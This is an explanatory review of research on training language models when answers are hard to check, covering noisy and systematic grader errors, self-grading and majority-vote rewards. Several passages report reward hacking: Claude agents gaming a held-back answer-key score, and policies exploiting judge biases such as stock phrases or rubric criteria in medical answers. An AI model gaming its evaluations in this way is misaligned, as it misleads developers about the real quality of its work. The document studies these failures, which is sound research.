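A Countdown answer is much easier to check than to find, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO, which doesn't use a checker, achieved about 94 per cent of the improvement achieved with one on Countdown, but only about 55 per cent on DeepMath. For poetry, the judge was another language model, GPT-5, so the gain shows that GPT-5 preferred the poems more often, but not whether human readers would agree.

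RARO needs no outside grader, but it still depends on the ability to recognise good work. The model learns to act as the critic, which needs to reason before it decides. When Cai and colleagues removed that reasoning, the smallest model's DeepMath accuracy fell from 41.3 to 35.9 per cent. People also had to recognise good work when they chose the expert examples. Cai and colleagues mention highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, as a plentiful source of such examples, and voters have already judged those answers.

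The method also trains the policy only to match the expert. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, even when the policy's answer is better, so a policy that noticeably improved on the expert would lose the comparison. A model that imitates many experts might still outperform each of them if they make different mistakes, for the same reason that students remove scattered errors.

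For strategy, the furniture maker would need many memos by good strategists. Choosing those strategists is difficult, but the company would have to judge each one only once, whereas a grader has to judge every attempt.

### Skill that carries over from checkable tasks

Developers can train a model on mathematics and code in the hope that it also gets better at strategy. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a small test of how far such training improves other skills. A larger student learned from a small mathematics specialist, using only mathematics problems. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9 to 56.5 per cent, above the specialist's 51.8. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose only from 26.3 to 27.0. A simpler method of copying the specialist also improved the science score but lowered the instruction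 score to 25.9.

The same training helped a lot on one new task and hardly at all on another. A program can check the answers in both tests, so neither result shows what would happen on a task whose answers a program can't check.

General working habits are the most likely to carry over. A model trained on code may learn to read the documentation first, test its work and abandon an approach that is failing. Those habits would help it notice when a memo contradicts its own figures, but they would help less with guessing rivals' prices, which depends on knowledge of the market. Commercial models are weak evidence either way, because outsiders rarely know which tasks a company trained on, and a skill that seems to have carried over may have been trained directly.

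### When recognition improves along with the model

The second claim requires less of training. Burns and colleagues observe that a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. If so, whenever a model gets better at producing work, it also gets better at checking it.

RARO gives some evidence for this. Cai and colleagues had the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used its critic to pick a winner through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. The model could often recognise a better answer among its own attempts when its first attempt would have been wrong, even in a field where fully checking an answer can be as hard as finding one. Comparing two answers is evidently easier than judging one alone.

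This helps only while the checker improves faster than the policy. A better policy makes subtler mistakes, so a checker that improves at the same pace will miss as many as before.

A check can also become useful without changing, if the attempts improve. One researcher showed this by asking 12 models, released over about three years from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Each model had three attempts. In the experiment, a small network learns to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two programs then take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

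GPT-3 soon drifted off the task. GPT-3.5 could build an ordinary digit classifier but got the debate wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. The code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle faults. In one case, a missing minus sign made the lying program cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three with GPT-5.6.

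On a pass-or-fail grade, almost every attempt fails until GPT-5, when the ability seems to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. A manager who rejects every memo a model writes because none is good enough to use could likewise miss several years of improvement.

The researcher also argues that the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because the attempts were so poor that a check would have found little difference between them. Once models produced partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could rank them. The same problem arises in training when every attempt in a group scores zero, but here it appeared over years instead of training steps. Some tasks may now seem impossible to verify because the attempts are still bad.

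The exercise covers one task, and later models may have benefited from reading about the experiment. More importantly, the researcher knew what a correct reproduction looked like, whereas nobody can yet write 14 requirements that separate a good idea for a new experiment from a bad one. The result is therefore a reason to measure partial progress in devising new experiments, but only weak evidence that models are making such progress.

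### How to measure progress without the missing check

Experimenters could detect nearly all the gains described here only because they had held back the correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues object that a truly hard-to-check task has no known correct answers to hold back, and EleutherAI makes the same point about its own line of research.

Not having the correct answers affects training as well as measurement. When Burns and colleagues stopped training on human preferences when the student's true accuracy peaked, the PGR typically rose by about 0.05. But they could find that peak only by checking the correct answers, so they did not count this as a valid method.

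Li and Cai prove a version of the objection by constructing two situations with the same teachers, teachers' labels and resulting students, but different correct labels. Training on the first teacher's labels gives a student whose error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Without correct labels, no procedure can reliably do better than a coin toss at distinguishing the two situations, even with unlimited unlabelled examples.

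In recent work by Anthropic, two researchers spent seven days on weak-to-strong methods with small open models and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97. A server scored the agents' ideas against a held-back answer key, so their research was easy to check. Even so, the agents gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder reported that the gain vanished in production. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in such research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

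The best reply is that testing a model takes far fewer graded attempts than training it. Training may take millions, as it did for R1-Zero. If a teacher judges memos correctly 60 per cent of the time and its student 75 per cent, about 200 carefully checked memos will usually show the difference. A company could pay a panel to spend weeks checking them, or wait for events to show whether they were right. Li and Cai reach a similar conclusion about choosing among teachers: the number of correct labels required depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, and does not grow with the size of the student.

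This reply works for common errors but not rare ones. If one memo in 100 contains a ruinous assumption, a sample of 200 memos will include about two with the flaw, too few to show whether training has made it rarer.

It also assumes that a better judge than the teacher can be found with enough money or effort. When the best experts all make the same mistake, as physicists did when they believed in the aether, even a careful test would count a model's improvement as a failure.

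## Random mistakes and repeatable mistakes in grading

A student model trained on a weak teacher's labels tends to learn the teacher's repeatable mistakes but not its random ones. The difference matters more in reinforcement learning, because the policy produces the work that the evaluator grades. If the evaluator wrongly accepts a recognisable kind of bad memo, the policy can learn to write more memos of that kind.

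The two views differ first on how accurate the evaluator has to be. An evaluator that is right slightly more than half the time can be enough if its mistakes are random. But if the mistakes are repeatable, the policy can learn to produce the outputs that are wrongly rewarded, which can ruin it even when the evaluator is right three times in four.

### The threshold for random mistakes

An evaluator can accept bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative). A single number, J, combines the two:

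J = share of good work accepted − share of bad work accepted

An evaluator that accepts 80 per cent of good memos and 25 per cent of bad ones has a J of 0.55. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. Accuracy is a worse guide because, if 80 per cent of memos are bad, an evaluator that rejects every memo is right 80 per cent of the time, but its J is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

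Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J steers the group-based update:

1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward of good attempts is simply the share of them that the evaluator accepts. The same goes for bad attempts, so the two averages differ by J.
2. The update subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation, σ. On average, the advantage of good attempts therefore exceeds that of bad ones by J / σ.
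3. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a bad attempt, and η the size of the training step. Then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

As long as the policy writes both good and bad attempts, everything on the right except J is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, bad attempts become rarer until they almost vanish. If J is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, bad attempts take over. A low but positive J slows learning without changing the final result. With a J of 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect evaluator. The last factor is zero when every attempt is bad, because training cannot reinforce good work that the policy never produces.

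Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped the verdicts at random at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the held-out problems on its first try.

| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
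| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicts. The two rows with a J of 0.3 also suggest that accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work. All the runs stopped after two passes through the training problems, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. Rad and colleagues also switched off the penalty for drifting from the frozen reference copy. According to their equations, noise lowers the final result when that penalty is on, because the reward pushes the model less strongly and the model settles closer to its starting point.

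### One average, three kinds of memo

The derivation treats all bad work as equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that the furniture maker's policy writes three kinds of memo. Good memos make up 20 per cent of attempts and pass 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary bad memos make up 78 per cent and pass 25 per cent of the time. The remaining 2 per cent are polished bad memos, which pass 95 per cent of the time.

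The evaluator accepts (0.78 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.95) / 0.80, or about 27 per cent, of all the bad memos. J is therefore about 0.53, well above zero. Now suppose each round trains the policy to reproduce the mix of memos that passed. Each kind's share then grows in proportion to its pass rate.

| Round | Good | Ordinary bad | Polished bad | Share of all memos accepted | J, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
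| 0 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 37% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 43% | 52% | 5% | 52% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 78% | 9% | 13% | 77% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 81% | 3% | 16% | 81% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 80% | 1% | 19% | 82% | −0.12 |
| 10 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 85% | −0.15 |
| 13 | 52% | 0% | 48% | 87% | −0.15 |
| 14 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 88% | −0.15 |
| 20 | 24% | 0% | 76% | 91% | −0.15 |

At first, good memos and polished bad memos both become more common as they replace ordinary bad ones. Once the ordinary bad memos are gone, polished bad memos start to replace good ones because they pass more often. The share of good memos peaks at 81 per cent in round 4, and polished bad memos overtake them in round 14. The acceptance rate, which is all the developer sees during training, rises throughout.

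If the evaluator had instead accepted each bad memo with the same 27 per cent probability, J would have started at the same value and the first round would have had the same result. But the share of good memos would have reached 95 per cent by round 4 and kept growing.

J turns negative in the same round that good work peaks, so it gives the right direction for the next step. It fails to predict later rounds because the mix of bad work changes, and the evaluator's average error rate changes with it. Rad and colleagues also note that the error rates may drift in practice, in which case the equation describes only the direction at that moment.

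An audit before training would hardly have helped. A sample of 200 memos would contain about four polished bad ones, which would lower J only from 0.55 to 0.53.

Unlike the evaluator in the earlier example of hidden flaws, this one rejects a fifth of the good memos, so a kind of bad memo can pass more often than good ones do. If it accepted all good memos, training would favour them even over a kind of bad memo that passed 95 per cent of the time.

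The growth rule is a simplification. In Rad and colleagues' fuller equations, how strongly training pushes each kind of attempt also depends on how common that kind is, so one that starts at 2 per cent would take longer to spread. A real training run might end before it takes over.

### What random mistakes cost

Many experiments have studied how grading errors affect learning, and their results appear to conflict. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026 and concluded that the structure of an evaluator's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it.

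The best-known evidence that training can work despite random grading mistakes comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues' *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for every attempt at a randomly chosen share of them. With rewards reversed on 40 per cent of the problems, the model's accuracy on a standard test still rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Training failed at 50 per cent, where J is zero.

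Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, dropped to zero accuracy when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30 per cent of the problems, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. They attribute the difference between the models to the reasoning ability each had acquired before this training. They also rewarded Qwen for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, and its accuracy peaked at 70.2 per cent before declining.

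That result makes the 72.0 per cent weaker evidence about learning from noisy grades. If Qwen can reach 70 per cent with no check on its answers, the training is mostly bringing out what the model already knew, and some of that may be memory of the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6 per cent of the test's problems word for word when given the first 60 per cent of each problem, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 did not carry over to two other model families.

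In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used a newer model, Qwen3 8B, and simple programming problems. They reversed all the grades in a randomly chosen share of groups. With up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within 1 point of its score with correct grades, and at 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower. These gaps are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 per cent, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

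They also explain why so much noise does so little damage. Reversing every grade in a group exactly reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is

(1 − q) × A + q × (−A) = (1 − 2q) × A

In the example of the four memos, an evaluator that caught the flaw gave the sound memo an advantage of +1.73. If the grades were reversed in 20 per cent of groups, the sound memo's average advantage would fall to +1.04, so training would still move in the right direction, but at about 60 per cent of the speed.

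Mistakes about single attempts do more harm than mistakes about whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the grades of 10 per cent of individual programs, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10 per cent of whole groups left it at 0.891. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, that errors on single attempts would hardly matter. One possible reason they do matter is the formula for the advantage. If all eight attempts in a group are right and the evaluator rejects one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. If the evaluator rejects all eight, every advantage is zero, so the mistake does no harm.

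Real checkers fall between these two cases. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined whether mistakes cluster within a group of attempts at the same problem, as they would if the attempts shared a feature that misleads the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that it found a correlation of 0.53 across groups of eight, though some of this may only reflect differences in problem difficulty.

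### Wrong answers in the answer key

In both noisy-grade experiments, the grading errors were random. A grader with a blind spot gives the same wrong verdict every time, and Plesner and colleagues write that their experiments do not model this.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied a persistent error of that kind. They used a set of mathematics problems whose answer key consisted of a model's supposedly wrong answers. Earlier researchers had trained on this set and reported almost no loss in performance, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4 per cent of the answers were right. They removed those problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with a correct key, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

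The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. When given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training, so training on the wrong answers had reduced the range of problems it could solve.

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made in ordinary work, rather than ones added for an experiment. They found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a widely used set of questions paired with database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 per cent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

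A policy cannot learn a general trick from such an error, since each wrong answer applies to only one question. This is probably why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing. But the errors did not average out. Some corrections for noisy rewards work when the errors are random and their rates are known. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these corrections failed on Zhu and Kang's data even when given the true error rates.

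Similarly, if a company grades a model's strategy memos against cases written up by consultants, and the consultants share a misconception with the model, the company will reward memos that repeat the misconception.

### Mistakes that a policy can learn to produce

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and repeatable errors directly. They chose sums with several decimal numbers, because a program can grade these perfectly, and built specific faults into the grader. A grading error counts as random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and as systematic, or repeatable, if it depends on some other property of the attempt. Before training, their two models got 20.6 and 16.2 per cent of the sums right.

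| Fault in the evaluator | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a word that tends to accompany sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
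| Accepts any answer containing a word that tends to accompany made-up results | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting good work did little lasting harm, even when the evaluator did so systematically, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. In an extreme case, the evaluator rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual.

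The effect of accepting wrong answers depended heavily on which fault the evaluator had. An evaluator that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step. From then on, nearly all attempts in a group earned the same reward, so the models stopped improving.

The two words show why the error rate is a poor guide. The models did not simply insert the word into their usual answers. They adopted the whole style of working that came with it, which was harmless for one word and disastrous for the other. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average true advantage of the attempts that contain a given feature, using the grades a perfect evaluator would have given. They then trained 51 further models, each with a different three-word phrase as the fault:

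- When a phrase was common from the start and went with worse work, training tended to collapse.
- When it went with better work, the phrase spread and the model stopped improving too early.
- When it was rarer and went with worse work, it tended to fade, because correct answers earned the reward without it.

A grader who overrates memos with a detailed market table may thus do limited harm, since writing the table probably requires some real analysis. Overrating memos that dismiss rivals in one confident sentence would do more harm, provided the policy already writes such sentences often enough for training to reinforce them.

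Egashira and colleagues also narrowed the tolerance so that the evaluator accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This evaluator made fewer mistakes at the start than the one that accepted near misses on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. It seems to have pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimation. A director who forgives optimistic sales forecasts but not pessimistic ones would similarly push staff towards forecasting too high.

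Learning also depends on how reliably bad work passes. When the most damaging word fooled the evaluator only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect evaluator. When the word fooled the evaluator 80 per cent of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. An evaluator can therefore miss a trick some of the time, as long as honest good work passes more often than the trick does.

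The experiments partly support the idea that rejecting good work can make matters worse. The less harmful word alone only stopped OLMo's progress early, but adding the rule against English answers led to complete collapse. The same combination only delayed Qwen, whose switch to Chinese also removed the English word. A milder rule about format made little difference.

Using a perfect evaluator at every tenth training step mostly restored normal progress where one of the milder faults had stopped it early. For the most damaging word, the perfect evaluator had to grade every second step. The models usually kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty evaluator, but they learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty evaluator then accepted everything, so the models could learn only from the perfect evaluator's grades.

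Egashira and colleagues planted these faults on purpose, and faults that arise naturally in an evaluator may be harder for a policy to find. Gupta and Joshi list cases in which the policy exploited such faults and cases in which it did not. In one, 94 per cent of a policy's outputs came to consist of a stock phrase that misled the language model grading them. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed after the policy found outputs that the judge wrongly accepted. In a third, incomplete tests let some faulty programs through, and training scores rose by 8.4 points while accuracy on properly tested problems hardly changed. But the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy had not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

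### Evaluators whose accuracy drifts

In the three-memo example, the evaluator's accuracy fell from about 75 per cent before training to 23 per cent by round 20, although the evaluator never changed.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) measured something similar by giving the same evaluator answers from weaker and stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one evaluator caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the models got stronger. Even if that evaluator had accepted every right answer, its J for the strongest model would have been at most 0.17. It rejected 49 per cent of the right answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6 per cent on the easiest ones. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the fixed evaluator, filtering out the answers it rejected helped weak and mid-strength models most.

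This experiment compared different models and did not follow one model through training, so it is indirect evidence that an evaluator becomes less reliable as the model trained on its grades improves. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis for evaluators that work from an answer key. The errors of programs that compare answers with a key seem to shift in the less dangerous direction. According to *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, these programs reject more right answers from stronger models, which express correct answers in more varied ways.

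No single level of accuracy is a safe minimum under these conditions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges that were up to 81 per cent accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Lv and colleagues, however, got good results on open-ended questions with an evaluator that was 75 per cent accurate.

### How far this carries to subjective work

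That open-ended experiment is one of the closer parallels to grading memos. Lv and colleagues trained evaluators to predict which of two answers people had found more helpful, and stopped their training at 85, 75 and 65 per cent accuracy. They used each evaluator to train a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B, and had GPT-4o and three graduate students compare the results. The copy trained with the most accurate evaluator won a net 4 per cent of comparisons against the copy trained with the middle one, and a net 25 per cent against the copy trained with the least accurate. The least accurate evaluator's scores also clustered around the middle, which could explain part of the gap.

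So moderate inaccuracy can be tolerable even where quality is a matter of judgement. But the training lasted only 200 steps, and longer training gives a policy more time to find the evaluator's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in a judge's score:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise varies from one grading to the next, while bias depends on features of the answer, such as its length or how much it flatters the reader. The policy can learn to supply those features to raise its score. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

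Two studies of medical answers found that this pressure grows during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger models served as the reference. As training with a weak grader went on, the grader marked more criteria as met. The panel disagreed with 39 per cent of these new marks early in training and with 65 per cent later. There was no such trend with a stronger grader.

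*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a judge related to the training evaluator with an unrelated judge. The share of doctors' criteria that the related judge accepted and the unrelated judge rejected rose from about a quarter to nearly half. Two judges shown the answers without any criteria preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. The results differed in other fields, where these two judges both preferred the trained model for writing and dialogue but disagreed about science.

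The exact thresholds from mathematics and code are unlikely to hold for strategy. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematical tasks. J also requires a standard of good work independent of the evaluator, which a disputed strategy may not have.

The mechanism should carry over better, because it depends only on which kinds of work pass most often. Human graders and language models both have consistent preferences across memos, so much of their error is likely to be repeatable. This supports the more pessimistic view for judgement-heavy work, at least when the policy already writes bad memos that fit those preferences.

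A developer can watch for the problem without knowing in advance what the policy will exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check, run every 20 training steps, in which the training evaluator and a stronger evaluator from a different model family grade the same answers. If one evaluator is merely too generous, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap means the policy is learning to raise the training evaluator's scores in particular.

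In the three-memo example, these repeated checks would take little work. Before training, a sample of 50 memos would probably contain one polished bad memo. By round 10, a sample of the same size would contain about 18, and a stronger judge would catch them if it could detect the flaw at all.

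## Whether a model can find its own errors

A stronger judge can catch mistakes that the training evaluator misses, but the developer of the best available model may not have one. They could instead let the model grade its own work. If the model could reliably tell its good memos from its bad ones, it could improve without anyone else recognising its errors.

A model may be able to find flaws it missed while writing a memo, because language models tend to check answers better than they produce them. Similarly, human writers often find mistakes when they reread a draft.

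### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Song and colleagues, measures how much self-grading can contribute. The model writes many answers, rates them, and either keeps only the ones it rates highly or gives those more weight. The generation-verification gap is the gain in quality:

gap = average quality after filtering or reweighting − average quality before

Suppose a model writes ten memos, of which four are sound, and keeps the five it rates highest. If three of those five are sound, the share of sound memos rises from 40 to 60 per cent and the gap is 0.2. If only two are sound, the share stays at 40 per cent and the gap is zero. In the second case the model rejected three of the six flawed memos, but it also rejected two of the four sound ones, so it did no better than a random choice of five would do on average.

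When the verdicts are a plain yes or no, the gap follows from J, the share of good work accepted minus the share of bad work accepted. If g is the share of good answers before filtering, then

gap = g(1 − g) × J / (share of answers accepted)

In the first case, J is 3/4 − 2/6, or about 0.42, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.2. A model can therefore learn from its own verdicts, like those of any other evaluator, only if their J is positive.

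Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement, which in this case gives 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. This relative gap grows with the amount of computation used to pre-train the model. Some small models have a gap of zero or less, so keeping the answers they score highest leaves the average unchanged or lowers it.

The gap can arise for several reasons. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates a computational gap (a Sudoku is harder to solve than to check), a factual gap (a name is easier to recognise than to recall) and an aesthetic gap (a reader can admire prose they could not write). Judging a strategy probably depends most on something like the aesthetic gap, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

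Davidson and colleagues studied the factual kind by teaching invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and they kept that ability better during later training on unrelated material. But when the researchers trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer and still confirmed the old one too. Similarly, a model could write a memo using this year's import tariff and then approve another that uses last year's.

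### Sharpening

A model's verdicts come from the same weights as its answers, so self-grading cannot add information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it can still make existing information easier to use. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it rates highest:

sharpened answer to x ≈ the answer y with the highest r_self(y | x)

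Here r_self is the model's own rating of y. In the simplest version, it is the log probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer.

A model may not produce its most probable answer, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts a memo with "expand" 60 per cent of the time and "wait" 40 per cent of the time. After "expand" it chooses evenly among three plans, so each has a probability of 20 per cent. After "wait" it always gives the same plan, so that plan has a probability of 40 per cent. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a memo that starts with "expand", although the most probable complete memo starts with "wait". Finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard, even though it is easy to compute the probability of a given answer.

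Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave better results than taking the most probable token at each step. Training some of the models on the selected answers also improved their performance, so they no longer needed the 50 samples.

Sharpening helps only when the answers a model favours are also the better ones. If the furniture maker's model favours the memo that assumes rivals will hold their prices, sharpening makes it write that memo more often.

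### What happens when a model trains on its own verdicts

A common way to train without an answer key is to use a majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and each attempt that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β set how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. Training fully against this reward changes p to

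p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. If each round doubles the odds, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 57, 73, 84, 91 and then 96 per cent. Real training moves the odds in the same direction, but by less at each step.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first it matched or beat a copy trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward continued to rise. Four other rewards, all derived from the model's confidence, also led to early gains and later decline. One of them made the answers ever shorter, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Two others led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The researchers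 varied the main training settings, and nearly all of them affected only the timing of the decline. The most stable combination delayed it for about 1,000 steps. Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires correct answers, as it did for Burns and colleagues.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

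Over 600 training steps, runs with 512 or more problems collapsed, while runs with 32 or 128 stayed stable. Even when He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong, the model's competition scores improved. The content of the labels can hardly explain that gain. Training may have strengthened some general habit, such as finishing with a clear answer, as it apparently did in the earlier experiments where Qwen models improved without correct rewards.

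Self-grading worked better on Countdown, the number puzzle that Cai and colleagues also used. Instead of measuring the model's confidence, He and colleagues asked it to check whether its expression was correct. The policy began to exploit the checker at around step 200, but the checker's accuracy then recovered and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 per cent to over 80 per cent. However, checking a Countdown expression takes only arithmetic, and no similar procedure exists for a guess about rivals' prices.

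### Removing the wrong verdicts

The collapse could come from wrong verdicts or from some other effect of training on a model's own output. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* by removing the problems on which the majority vote was wrong. Training then remained stable in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. When they left the wrong votes in, the votes became less accurate during training, and performance then dropped sharply. So a model can learn from its own correct verdicts, but someone has to identify them.

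A wrong majority vote does more damage when some of the attempts are right than when none are. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and five agree on a wrong answer while three are right. The vote rewards the five and penalises the three, so every advantage has the opposite sign from the correct one. If all eight attempts are wrong, correct grading would give them the same reward and the model would learn nothing, but the vote pushes it in an arbitrary direction. Wang and colleagues measure the damage as the distance between the correct advantages and the ones the vote produces, which is about 5.7 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

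They then assumed that a developer could obtain correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems. Small classifiers, trained on the answers already obtained, predicted which votes were probably wrong and which of those would do the most harm. The developer obtained correct answers for the problems with the most harmful votes, kept the votes that looked reliable and dropped the rest. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

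| Model | Before training | Own votes only | Correct answers for a random 20% | Correct answers for a chosen 20% | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Wang and colleagues aimed for the best version of the model at any point in training, so the scores for training on the model's own votes do not show the later collapse. Adding correct answers for a random fifth of the problems hardly helped, because wrong votes on the rest still harmed training. Training on that fifth alone, without any votes, worked better. Part of the full method's benefit therefore comes from ignoring doubtful verdicts.

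This suggests that the furniture maker could have an expert check the memos where the model's verdict is most likely to be misleading. But the classifiers need reliable verdicts to learn from, which in mathematics come from an answer key.

### How capable the model has to be

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, gave models only a set of puzzles without answers. In each puzzle, some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The model wrote several solutions, judged each one several times, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. In a second method, the model also revised the solutions it had rejected and trained on pairs of a rejected solution and its accepted revision. The training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had two to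 eight.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | Verdicts from the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The "own verdicts" column shows results for the best of four rules for how consistently the model had to accept a solution. With the other three rules, the smallest model got worse. It often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones when it revised its work. The largest model came close to the result with true answers.

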